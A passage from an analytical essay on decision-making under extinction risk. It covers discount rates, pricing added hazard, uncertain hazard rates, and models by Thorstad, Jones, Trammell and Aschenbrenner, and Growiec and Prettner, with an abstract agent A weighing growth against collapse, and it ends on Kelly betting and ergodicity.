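The review's rate represented background hazards, such as a meteorite strike, that would occur whatever governments did about the climate. It suits decisions such as how much to spend today on a sea wall that will protect a city in 2150, because the wall doesn't affect whether humanity survives until then. Beard and Kaczmarek say that a planner may discount for the part of the extinction risk that does not depend on the choice at hand, but should evaluate any risk the choice itself creates "at cost", by counting everything that would be lost in an extinction. They credit the point to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng.

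### Charging an act for the danger it adds

Pricing collapse means charging an act for the change it makes to the chance of survival. To find the price, split the agent's future into the present year and everything after it:

*V* = this year's payoff + (1 − *h*) × *V*′

where *V*′ is the value of the future from next year on, if the agent gets there. An act that raises this year's hazard by Δ lowers the total by Δ × *V*′. The price is therefore the added risk multiplied by the value of the whole remaining future, and the act is worth doing only if it brings in more than that.

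In an invented example with no pure time preference, a safe course yields 1 a year at an annual hazard of 0.1%, so it is worth 1/0.001 = 1,000. A risky course yields 1.5 a year at an annual hazard of 0.6%, so it is worth 1.5/0.006 = 250, a quarter as much despite the 50% higher yield. It would have to yield 6 a year to match the safe course.

Now take an agent that has learned to discount for collapse. It looks at the world, sees that civilisation faces a 0.6% yearly hazard (because the agent is running the risky programme), and adopts 0.6% as its discount rate. It applies this rate to both courses, gets 167 for the safe one and 250 for the risky one, and carries on with the risky one. Switching to the lower rate does not help:

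| Hazard the agent applies | Safe course | Risky course | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each course's own | 1,000 | 250 | Safe |
| 0.6% to both | 167 | 250 | Risky |
| 0.1% to both | 1,000 | 1,500 | Risky |

If the agent applies the same discount rate to both courses, the rate cancels out and the comparison is still 1.5 against 1. Discounting every future payoff therefore doesn't account for the danger, though the agent may believe it does, because it marks down the safe course for a danger that only the risky course would bring. A discount rate is for comparing small changes along a path the planner has already chosen, and here the agent is still choosing the path.

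The agent can make the same mistake one year at a time. Suppose it is on the safe course and considers a single risky year before going back. It would gain 0.5 in payoff, but adding 0.5 percentage points of risk to a future worth 1,000 creates an expected loss of 5, ten times the gain. The agent would probably survive the year, however, and conclude that the risk had been worth taking.

If the agent expects to be reckless from next year on anyway, its future is worth 250, and the expected loss from a risky year falls to 1.25. That is still more than the 0.5 it would gain, so a single safe year is worthwhile even for an agent with no hope of reforming. But its past choices have made each further risk look less harmful than it should. *V*′ should be the value of the best course the agent could still follow, so an agent that can return to safety should keep using 1,000.

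Pure time preference can reverse the verdict. The two courses tie when

1/(*r* + 0.001) = 1.5/(*r* + 0.006)

which happens at *r* = 0.9%, where both are worth 100. An agent more impatient than that should take the risky course even after pricing the danger correctly. This is a good reason for A to be careful about where its discount rate came from. If it has borrowed a rate of 1% or 2% from a finance ministry or a bond market, it may be treating the end of its own existence as a minor expense without ever having decided to be impatient.

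The price in these sums covers only A's own loss, and leaves out what B and everyone else would lose if A destroyed civilisation.

### When the future is short anyway

The longer an agent could otherwise expect to last, the more it loses by taking on extra risk. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a payoff of 1 a year, the future is worth 1,000, so adding 0.1 percentage points of risk for one year means an expected loss of a full year's payoff. With a background hazard of 2%, the future is worth only 50, and the expected loss from the same added risk is a twentieth of a year's payoff.

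The background hazard can change which course is best, because an agent that expects disaster soon, whatever it does, has less to lose by adding to the danger. The earlier bargain offered 50% more payoff in return for an extra 0.5 percentage points of hazard every year. With a background hazard of 0.1%, the safe course is worth 1,000 and the risky course 250. At 1%, both are worth 100. At 2%, the risky course is worth 60 and the safe course 50.

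So A has a motive to exaggerate the background hazard. If its leaders can persuade themselves that civilisation is probably doomed, almost any programme looks acceptable. But A may be causing much of that hazard itself, and it must leave its own contribution out of the background. Part of what remains comes from the conduct of rivals. B's restraint lowers that part, which gives A more to lose from the risks it takes.

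Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, applies similar arithmetic to efforts to prevent human extinction. He argues that the belief that the risk this century is high, perhaps 20%, undermines the belief that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Many philosophers hold both beliefs and tend to think that the first supports the second.

He begins with a model he takes from Ord, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *R*. The whole future is then worth *v*(1 − *R*)/*R*. If *R* is 20%, that is only four times the value of a century, and if *R* is 0.1%, it is 999 times. Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, leaving later centuries as they were. The chance of survival rises by *fR*. Surviving the century is worth *v*/*R*, counting the century itself and everything that follows.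 The gain is

*fR* × *v*/*R* = *fv*

and the level of risk has dropped out. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Eliminating this century's risk altogether is worth one century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

Comparing proportional cuts in risk may unfairly favor the pessimist, since halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one. If we instead cut risk by one percentage point, the gain is 0.01*v*/*R*, which is a twentieth of a century's value when the risk is 20% and half a century's value when it is 2%. This is the price of risk again, applied to removing risk instead of adding it.

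Thorstad then tries assumptions more favourable to his opponents. If the value of centuries grows linearly, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times the present one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 20% and 50*v* when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5*v* and 49,950*v*. Growth raises the value of safety at every level of risk, but far more when the risk is low, because only a long-lived civilisation reaches the more valuable centuries. If value does not grow, cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, starting from 20%, is worth only five-ninths of a century.

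He also suggests that people who want to give the far future little weight could appeal to high risk instead of pure time preference. At a risk of 20% per century, a benefit ten centuries away keeps about 11% of its value, even if later people matter just as much. Thorstad (2024) also argues, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that correcting three common errors pushes the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates.

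Thorstad argues against the claim of astronomical value, which A does not need to make. A only needs to know whether the potential loss from a particular risk outweighs the gain, and a future worth a few hundred years of payoff can be enough to rule out many risks. But if background hazard is high and will stay high, his argument weakens A's reason to be careful.

The obvious reply is that the risk may not stay high. Thorstad accepts that his conclusion would fail if humanity were living through a short "time of perils" followed by very low risk, though he doubts the arguments for expecting one. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more generally to applying the same rate of risk every year. Nuclear war and asteroids are state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a given condition, so they build up year after year. But the author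 thinks that artificial superintelligence is at least partly a transition risk, which humanity faces once in passing from one condition to another. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but if it doesn't, much of the danger may be over. If it turns out to be impossible to build, humanity never faces the risk. Treating it as a fixed yearly hazard counts the danger again each year, even after humanity has survived it.

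The response also points out that a catastrophe justifies discounting everything after it only if it causes extinction. This is a good reply to Thorstad, who is discussing humanity's future, but it is much less useful to A, which could disappear in a disaster that most people survive.

Another reply is that something may secure humanity's survival for good. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance of this at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement. Even so, a small chance makes a large difference. Suppose the risk is 20% a century, but those who survive this century have a 5% chance of finding that it has dropped permanently to 0.1%. Getting through this century is then worth about 55*v* instead of 5*v*, and removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth 0.55*v* instead of 0.05*v*.

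The objection in these replies is that no one is in a position to know that the hazard is high, constant and permanent, and I think this is where the argument is weakest. The replies contain no objection to Thorstad's algebra.

### When nobody knows the hazard

If the Stern rate were certain and permanent, humanity would have a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, which supplies these figures, considers the 90% chance of surviving a century that the rate implies plausible but the longer-term odds of survival far too low, a problem that comes from treating the rate as certain.

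Suppose instead that A gives even odds to two possibilities. Either the hazard is 0.1% a year for ever, or it is 2% a year for ever. A's chance of surviving *t* years is the average of the chances in the two cases:

*S*(*t*) = ½e^(−0.001*t*) + ½e^(−0.02*t*)

Over 100 years, this comes to 52%, equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.65% a year. Over 500 years, it comes to 30%, equivalent to only 0.24% a year. A will almost certainly be gone by year 500 in the dangerous case, so nearly all of its chance of surviving that long comes from the safe case.

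| Years from now | Chance of surviving that long | Average hazard over the period | Hazard at that date, for a survivor | Survivor's belief that the hazard is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 1.05% | 50% |
| 50 | 66% | 0.83% | 0.63% | 72% |
| 100 | 52% | 0.65% | 0.35% | 87% |
| 200 | 42% | 0.44% | 0.14% | 98% |
| 500 | 30% | 0.24% | 0.10% | over 99.9% |

A known, constant hazard justifies a constant discount rate, but an uncertain one justifies a rate that falls with delay. The biologist Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this to explain why people and animals seem to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in the same year that planners should discount the far future at the lowest rate they consider possible. Dasgupta and Maskin note that he used this result to support declining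 discount rates for public investment.

Weitzman's argument about uncertain interest rates set off a long dispute, because averaging the future values of an investment instead of its present values gives a rate that rises with time. Uncertainty about survival avoids that problem because the chance of being alive in year 500 is the average of the chances in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is.

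An agent that averages the hazards instead will undervalue its future. The average of 0.1% and 2% is 1.05%, which makes a steady payoff of 1 worth about 95, whereas averaging the two values, 1,000 and 50, gives 525. The earlier bargain raises the payoff by half and adds 0.5 percentage points of hazard. An agent that averages the hazards will slightly prefer the risky course, at 97 to 95, even though the safe course is worth more on average, at 525 to 155.

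Assuming the worst is not a safeguard either. An agent that plans as if the hazard were certainly 2%, to be prudent, will value its future at 50 and take the risky course. Doubts about the safety of its own programme give it a reason for caution, but assuming a high background hazard makes it seem to have less to lose from further risk.

The result depends on how much credence A gives to the low hazard, and there may be no good evidence for any particular figure. But A doesn't need a precise figure in this example, because the safe course is better as long as A gives the 0.1% hazard a probability of at least about 1.3%. Below that, the dangerous case dominates the calculation and the risky course is better.

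Under other beliefs, the future's value can depend much more on the lowest hazards A considers possible. Suppose A's average estimate is still 1%, but its credence is spread exponentially over all possible hazards, with lower rates more likely than higher ones. Its chance of surviving *t* years is then 1/(1 + 0.01*t*), so it has a 9% chance of lasting a millennium, compared with about one in 22,000 if it knew the hazard was 1%. Without pure time preference or a finite horizon, the expected value of its future is infinite, because A gives some credence to hazards arbitrarily close to zero. A planner who gets this result should question the belief about very low hazards before acting on the total.

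### Why a falling rate need not upset the plan

Economists distrust falling discount rates because they can make people abandon their own plans. Dasgupta and Maskin cite Robert Strotz's observation that people start saving for Christmas early in the year and then spend the money on a summer holiday. Someone who applies a high rate to the next few months and a low rate to later ones will plan to be patient later, but when those later months get close, they will apply the high rate to them too.

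An agent whose discount rate falls because it is unsure of the hazard can avoid this if it learns from surviving. Suppose A can have a payoff of 1 in year 100 or 1.3 in year 150. Today, its chances of surviving to those dates are 52% and 45.5%, so the expected payoffs are 0.52 and 0.59, and it plans to wait. If it reaches year 100, it will be 87% confident that the hazard is low. Its chance of surviving another fifty years will then be 87.5%, so the later payoff will have an expected value of 1.14, and A will still prefer to wait.

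Today A compares the two payoffs using the survival chances *S*(100) and *S*(150). In year 100 it divides both by *S*(100), since it has already survived that long, which leaves their ratio unchanged. So when A reaches the second century, it will use the low rate it had planned to use.

Suppose A has learned nothing and in year 100 again gives the two hazards even odds. It will estimate a 66% chance of surviving another fifty years, value the later payoff at 0.86, and take the immediate payoff of 1. A's failure to learn causes the inconsistency, which the falling rate alone would not have produced.

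A's survival is evidence that the hazard is low, even though A will find that it has survived whenever it is in a position to check. A's beliefs today imply that it has a 90% chance of reaching year 100 if the hazard is low and a 14% chance if it is high. If A gets there and doesn't treat its survival as evidence that the hazard is low, it will abandon its plan just as the forgetful agent does.

Dasgupta and Maskin distinguish two phenomena that are both called hyperbolic discounting. An agent may be more patient when comparing two payoffs that are both far away, and it may change its mind about the same two payoffs as they approach. Sozou's model explains the greater patience but not the change of mind. In fact, they argue, someone who has watched the danger fail to arrive should become less inclined to take the earlier payoff. An agent that had allowed for this in advance would not change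 its mind.

They also show that a change of mind can be rational for a different reason. Suppose their blackbird can watch either the raspberries or a bush of blackberries, which are more nourishing but will probably ripen later. Either fruit might ripen early. As the days pass and neither does, the hope of an early crop fades, which lowers the expected value of watching the blackberries more because they are more nourishing. The bird may therefore rationally watch the blackberries first and switch to the raspberries later. Similarly, A might hold back in the hope that a safe route to the technology will appear soon, and have a reason to reconsider if it doesn't. A should still count the danger added by its next action against taking that action.

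A learns slowly from surviving. Ten quiet years raise its belief in the low hazard from 50% to only 55%, because it would probably have survived them even if the hazard were high. This inference also holds only if the hazard stays the same, so decades without a nuclear war provide little evidence about the risk from a technology that did not exist during most of them.

Learning also changes how much A expects to lose from the risks it creates. At the start, its future is worth 525 years' payoff, so an extra 0.1 percentage points of hazard for one year reduces that value by about half a year's payoff. If A survives a century, its future is worth 876 years' payoff, and the same risk reduces it by nearly nine-tenths of a year's payoff. Survival may also convince A that its own programme adds less danger than it feared, which would lower the expected loss from the programme. A has to keep the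 two lessons separate, because a lower background hazard makes its future more valuable and so increases the loss from any given added risk.

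## How much danger a lone planner should accept for growth

In the earlier bargain, A accepted extra danger in return for a fixed 50% rise in its yearly payoff. With a technology programme, the payoff usually keeps growing for as long as the programme runs, and so does the amount A would lose in a collapse. To see where a sensible planner would stop, we leave B out for now and assume that one planner controls the whole programme and bears all its risk.

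### When to stop

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how long society should run an advanced AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Running the AI for *T* years at growth rate *g* multiplies consumption per person by e^(*gT*). At a yearly risk *h*, the chance that anyone survives is e^(−*hT*). Survivors enjoy the higher consumption, *c*, for ever. His worked figures appear in the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023).

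Let *u*(*c*) be the utility of a year of life at consumption *c*, with death counted as zero. One more year of the AI adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of one extra unit of consumption, and costs *h* × *u*(*c*) in lives put at risk. The planner should carry on until the two are equal, which happens when

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*h*

The left-hand side, *v*, is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones takes $250,000 as a typical value for a year of life in the United States, where consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, the planner should stop when *v* reaches 10.

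This rule does not depend on the planner's patience. In Jones's model the gain and the loss both last forever, so a higher discount rate shrinks them by the same proportion. Patience mattered in the earlier example of a single risky year because the gain lasted only a year while the loss was permanent.

The time *v* takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to *v*. If today's consumption is 1, then *v*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a 33% chance of catastrophe.

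The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. It is 1 for logarithmic utility. When the coefficient is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which stays below 7 however rich people become. The value of a year of life is then 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner stops after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of catastrophe.

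SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, quotes Jones as finding the one-in-three gamble surprising. The gain from it is also small, since forty years of the AI raise the logarithmic planner's expected utility from 6 to 6.7, or about 12%. If the planner has misjudged the curve and risk aversion is really 2, the same forty years lower expected utility from 6 to 4.7. A planner that stops after 4.5 years when utility is really logarithmic misses about 8% of the expected utility it could have had, while one that runs the AI for 40 years when risk aversion is 2 loses about 23%. A planner unsure of the curve therefore has a reason to stop early.

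The yearly risk matters just as much. At 2%, *g*/*h* is 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never start, whichever of these curves applies. The answer changes at a risk of about 1.7%. Jones says that his 1% and 2% are "completely made up" and that the real uncertainty surely covers both.

### Freedom of action in place of consumption

A can use the same rule by replacing consumption with the number of its options and utility with freedom of action. Suppose A has eight options and that the number grows in proportion to its resources. If A measures its freedom of action by the logarithm of the number of options, *v* is the natural logarithm of that number. At the start *v* is 2.1, far below Jones's 6, so A has much further to grow before it stops the programme, at about 22,000 options.

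If A values its options by how well they would serve a random goal, the value of having more options levels off. On the earlier scoring, eight options were worth 0.89, death was worth 0.50, and no number of options could be worth more than 1. With this scoring, A stops accepting danger for growth when it has about 20 options.

| What the planner values | *v* at the start | Growth before stopping | Years | Chance of catastrophe |
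|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, logarithmic utility (Jones) | 6 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| Consumption, risk aversion of 2 (Jones) | 6 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| Consumption, risk aversion of 3 (Jones) | 6 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |
| Eight options, by logarithm | 2.1 | 2,750-fold | 79 | 55% |
| Eight options, best of several random goals | 3.9 | 2.5-fold | 9 | 9% |

An agent that counted its options one by one would never stop, because its *v* stays at 1.

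The logarithmic result also depends on how finely A describes its options. If A described the same eight options in fifty times finer detail, it would count about 400. Then *v* would start at 6 and A would stop after 40 years, like Jones's logarithmic planner, which would halve the length of its programme. The rule therefore works only if A has already decided which differences between options matter.

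### Wealth, longer lives and delayed catastrophe

In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble at the moment society adopts the AI. Success raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. With risk aversion of 2, the planner should accept a risk of up to 4.9%, and with risk aversion of 3, up to 1.9%. Even if the AI delivered infinite consumption at once, these limits would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because utility levels off as consumption grows, leaving little more to gain. But with logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

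Longer lives raise the acceptable danger far more than greater wealth does, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If the AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limits under 10% growth would rise to 29% and 26.5%.

The equivalent for A would be a technology that lowers the background hazard. Halving that hazard would double A's expected lifespan, so without pure time preference, A should accept a one-off risk of up to 50% for that, even if it gained no new options. Since a promise of lasting safety can justify almost any gamble, A should demand much better evidence for it than for a promise of growth.

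Jones leaves out spending money to make the AI safer, or waiting until someone does. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much a benevolent planner would pay for safety, and allow the catastrophe to come long after the AI arrives. They find that if utility is bounded, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to build the AI at all if the risk could not be eliminated. The gains from growth can outweigh the loss from extinction only if utility is unbounded, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

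One of their hazard rates rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth raises the hazard by the same amount every year. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. After a century the hazard is only 1% a year and the chance of having survived is 61%, but after two centuries that chance is 14%. A planner that judged this growth by its first few decades would miss most of the danger.

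Growiec and Prettner warn that their measure of risk aversion comes from how individuals spread their spending over time, which may have little to do with how humanity should treat extinction. The value chosen for risk aversion matters at the levels of risk that forecasters discuss. They report that in March 2026, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. If 3% were the one-off risk in Jones's second model, a planner with risk aversion of 2 would accept it in return for 10% growth, but one with risk aversion of 3 would refuse.

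### Why standing still can be fatal

Jones's planner faces no danger once it stops developing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the December version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that growth should not be compared with perfect safety if dangerous technologies already exist. For example, a world that stopped inventing today would still have nuclear weapons.

Their argument, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, set out in full, begins by plotting the hazard rate over time. The area under the curve is the cumulative risk, *X*, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is

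*S* = e^(−*X*)

Civilisation has a chance of lasting only if the area is finite. A constant hazard, however small, gives an infinite area. So does a hazard that falls too slowly. If it starts at 0.5% a year and halves every century, *X* is 0.72 and the chance of survival is 49%. If it falls to a half after one century, a third after two and a quarter after three, the area keeps growing without limit and catastrophe is certain in the end. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only dangers that people create. They cite an estimate that natural ones amount to less than one in 870,000 a year.)

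If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, the risk incurred at each level is the yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent there, so moving twice as fast halves the risk. In an invented example, technology passes through three stages of fifty years each, with yearly hazards of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.2%, and is perfectly safe after that. The planner can halt in the first stage, continue at the same pace, or go twice as fast.

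| Chance of surviving | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt in the first stage | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| Normal speed | 95% | 74% | 67% | 67% |
| Double speed | 86% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Halting is the safest course over two centuries but the most dangerous over a thousand years. Doubling the speed means reaching the worst stage sooner but also leaving it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result concerns survival without any time limit, and they accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down. If A plans only fifty years ahead, the result gives it no reason to hurry.

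The example also assumes a safe stage at the end. If none exists, getting through the next few stages sooner still leaves the area infinite. Catastrophe is then certain with or without a temporary acceleration, though the acceleration can change when it comes. For an agent that wants to keep its options for as long as possible, postponing catastrophe by a century is a large gain, even though the chance of surviving forever is zero either way.

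### How wealth can make danger rise and then fall

The hazard might fall because richer societies spend more on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technology sets the most that society could consume, *Z*, and a planner chooses what share of it, *x*, to consume. The rest goes on safety, or is lost because the planner bans dangerous products. The hazard rate is

*h* = *k* *Z*^α *x*^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

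where *k* is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard if the share stays the same, and consuming a smaller share lowers it.

While society is poor, extra consumption is valuable and the future is not yet worth much, so the planner keeps *x* at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As society grows richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, and at some point the planner starts giving up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard then peaks and falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and have proposed similar ones for inequality and pollution.

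Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on the utility curve. With α = 1, β = 2 and risk aversion of 2, the planner balances lost consumption against added safety by shrinking *x* in proportion to *Z*^(−2/3) once the value of the future has levelled off. Consumption then grows in proportion to the cube root of technology, and the hazard falls by the same factor. If technology grows by 2% a year, the hazard halves about once a century. If the decline starts from a hazard of 0.2% a year, the remaining area under the hazard curve is 0.3 and the chance of lasting for ever is 74%. With 4% growth and the same starting hazard, the chance is 86%.

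Expected growth can also make people safer before it arrives, because a planner that foresees a richer future has more to lose and so accepts less danger today.

Logarithmic utility gives a worse result. With the same α and β, 2% growth and a pure time preference of 1%, the annual hazard eventually falls to roughly 0.5 divided by the number of years elapsed, which is 0.5% in year 100 and 0.05% in year 1,000. But the cumulative hazard is infinite, and the chance of survival halves each time civilisation's age quadruples. If A values its options logarithmically, growing wealth therefore lowers its annual risk, but its chance of surviving forever is still zero.

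*Life and Growth*, an earlier paper by Jones, describes a similar shift towards safety as people get rich. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety" and takes it as a reason to give safety more weight relative to faster growth. Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson, that society should get rich sooner. Both can be right, because a planner that is already rich should spend more on safety now, while faster growth might still shorten the dangerous period.

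### Danger from moving fast

So far the danger has all been state risk. New technology also brings transition risk, as when a laboratory creates a new virus or switches on an AI whose behaviour no one can predict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, give it a yearly hazard proportional to

(speed of progress)^ζ

Faster progress raises the yearly hazard but takes fewer years to get equally far. If the yearly hazard is proportional to speed^ζ, the risk per step forward is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). When ζ is 1, as when each experiment carries its own fixed danger, speed doesn't change the total risk, because the same experiments just happen sooner. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk of making the same progress, perhaps because people running many experiments at once have less time to learn from each. Stopping progress removes this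 kind of danger.

When both kinds of danger are present, slower progress means more state risk and less transition risk. With ζ = 2, the risk of each step is

state hazard / speed + transition hazard × speed

where today's speed is 1 and both hazards are measured at that speed. The safest speed is the square root of the state hazard divided by the transition hazard. If four-fifths of today's danger is state risk, the planner should move twice as fast as now. If only one-fifth is, it should move at half the present speed. It should stop only if there is no state risk at all.

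The December 2025 version has the same general conclusion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept, in a passage quoted in the business blog post *Strategy* (2PM, 2026), that the safest growth rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. That rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. They add that it "may easily be high", and that below it, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. A therefore faces Jones's trade-off only when its growth is already above the safest rate.

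How far the safest rate is from the present one is guesswork. One commenter on Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* started from Ord's estimate of about 19% for human-made existential risk over the next century and thought that halting growth might reduce it to between 0.3% and 4%. Someone replied that most of Ord's figure comes from technologies he expects later in the century. They suggested that if today's hazard is 1% per century, existing weapons and climate instability probably account for most of it, so halting research might lower it only to 0.8%. The first estimate includes the risk from future technologies, while the second covers only today's hazard. Halting would avoid most of the danger Ord expects this century, but a hazard of 0.8% per century would still be fatal eventually.

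### Whether the danger really falls later

Hurrying through a dangerous period makes sense only if a safer one follows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that people have mostly asserted the "time of perils" without much defence, and they offer the effect of wealth as a reason to believe in it. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of his *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers this the best argument for it. He objects that Aschenbrenner's original model ties danger to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology.

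The newer model makes the hazard rise with technology directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it answers him. But much of the argument depends on β exceeding α. Suppose society holds its consumption steady while technology doubles, so that *x* halves. With α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard halves. If instead α = 2 and β = 1, the hazard would double, and spending on safety could never catch up with technology.

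Which case applies depends on whether a society can make a dangerous discovery harmless by spending money or by choosing not to use the discovery. A society can leave a nuclear design unbuilt, but a published recipe for a pathogen is harder to contain. One participant in the forum discussion made a similar point about AI, that once people know how to build a dangerous system, it may not matter whether they build one or a hundred. I don't think economic history can settle this. Rich countries have cleaned up many kinds of pollution, but they had years of dirty air to learn from, and no society could learn from its own extinction in the same way.

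### Speeding up only some technologies

A general acceleration brings forward both vaccines and engineered pathogens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging engineered pathogens may lower the risk more than speeding or slowing everything. In the three-stage example, halving the hazard at every stage gives the same 82% chance of survival as doubling the speed, but a higher chance of surviving the first fifty years (98% rather than 86%).

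A planner with this choice has little reason to speed up growth for the sake of safety. A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argues that people worried about existential risk mostly try to raise the share of resources spent on safety, which need not require faster growth. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* similarly treats selective development as an alternative to both accelerating and shutting everything down. But it is hard to tell safe technologies from dangerous ones in advance, since the same laboratory methods may help make a vaccine or make a pathogen more dangerous.

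Acceleration can do harm if safety improves over time independently of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1 + *t*)², that falls on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the area under the hazard curve is finite and survival is possible. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the area is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Treaties, inspection systems and trust between governments may well develop on a fixed schedule too, because faster research does not speed up negotiations.

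### When no single planner decides

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, raised a different objection in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that wealth will not necessarily make people choose safety, because fear of losing to a competitor, or of being conquered, can drive spending on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". Risk falls in the second half of the Kuznets curve only if the planner gives up consumption to reduce it. A state that expects its rival to exploit this sacrifice may refuse to make it, however rich the state is.

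Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result holds even if the planner is imperfect and cares little about the distant future. But they also say that acceleration can raise risk given "sufficiently extreme policy failures". Shulman objects that such failures may be normal among rival states. Growiec and Prettner make a related point about AI. They expect a few political leaders or company heads to take the gamble on everyone's behalf, and they think these people may be unusually tolerant of existential risk or feel that competition forces them to take it.

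With Jones's figures, the choice of how long to run a risky programme can depend greatly on who makes it. Suppose that A and B are equally rich and both have logarithmic utility, but only A gains from A's programme, which would kill both if it failed. A, counting only its own loss, would run the programme for 40 years. A planner for both would count the loss of a year of life twice. At a 1% risk, that expected loss is worth 12% of a year's consumption, more than the 10% growth A would gain, so the planner would never start the programme.

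## Ruin, risk aversion and very small probabilities

The planners in Jones's models choose the course with the highest expected value, so a valuable enough gain can outweigh almost any chance of losing everything. A sensible agent might not choose this way when the loss would leave it with no further choices.

### Double or nothing

Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet on a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. Heads doubles the stake and tails loses it. Betting everything multiplies expected wealth by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 each round, so a gambler who maximises expected wealth bets everything every time. After 20 rounds, expected wealth is 1.02²⁰, or about 1.49, times the original amount. But the gambler has anything left only if all 20 flips land heads, which has a probability of 0.51²⁰, or about 1.4 in a million. The average still rises because a gambler who wins all 20 flips has about a million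 times the original amount, but nearly everyone who plays ends up with nothing.

The gambler never reaches a stopping point, because one more round always raises the expected stake by 2%. An agent that gives every additional option the same value would gamble with its survival in the same way. With eight options, it would accept a bet that offered a 51% chance of sixteen options and a 49% chance of collapse, and if it won, it would bet again.

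### Betting for growth

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed a rule that avoids this. The gambler bets a fraction *f* of their wealth each round, and chooses *f* to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. For the 51% coin, that means maximising

0.51 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.49 × ln(1 − *f*)

The best fraction of wealth to bet is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2%. In the long run, wealth then grows by about 0.02% a round and doubles roughly every 3,500 rounds. A gambler who bets more than about 4% each round gets poorer in the long run, even though every bet is favourable. A gambler who bets everything risks ending up with zero wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no prize can compensate for that risk.

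In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) argue that a rational individual should maximise growth over time. In their example, a fair coin raises the player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. A player who starts with $1 has an expected wealth of $131 after 100 rounds, but the median player has about half a cent and only 14% of players are ahead. A player who bet a quarter of their wealth each time would gain about 0.6% a round in the long run.

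Peters and Gell-Mann point out that the expected value is an average over many parallel players. It matters to someone in a large group that shares its winnings, but a lone player gets only one sequence of coin tosses. Daniel Bernoulli introduced the logarithm in 1738 to describe how people value money. Peters and Gell-Mann argue that the logarithm needs no psychological justification, because it follows from the way gains and losses multiply.

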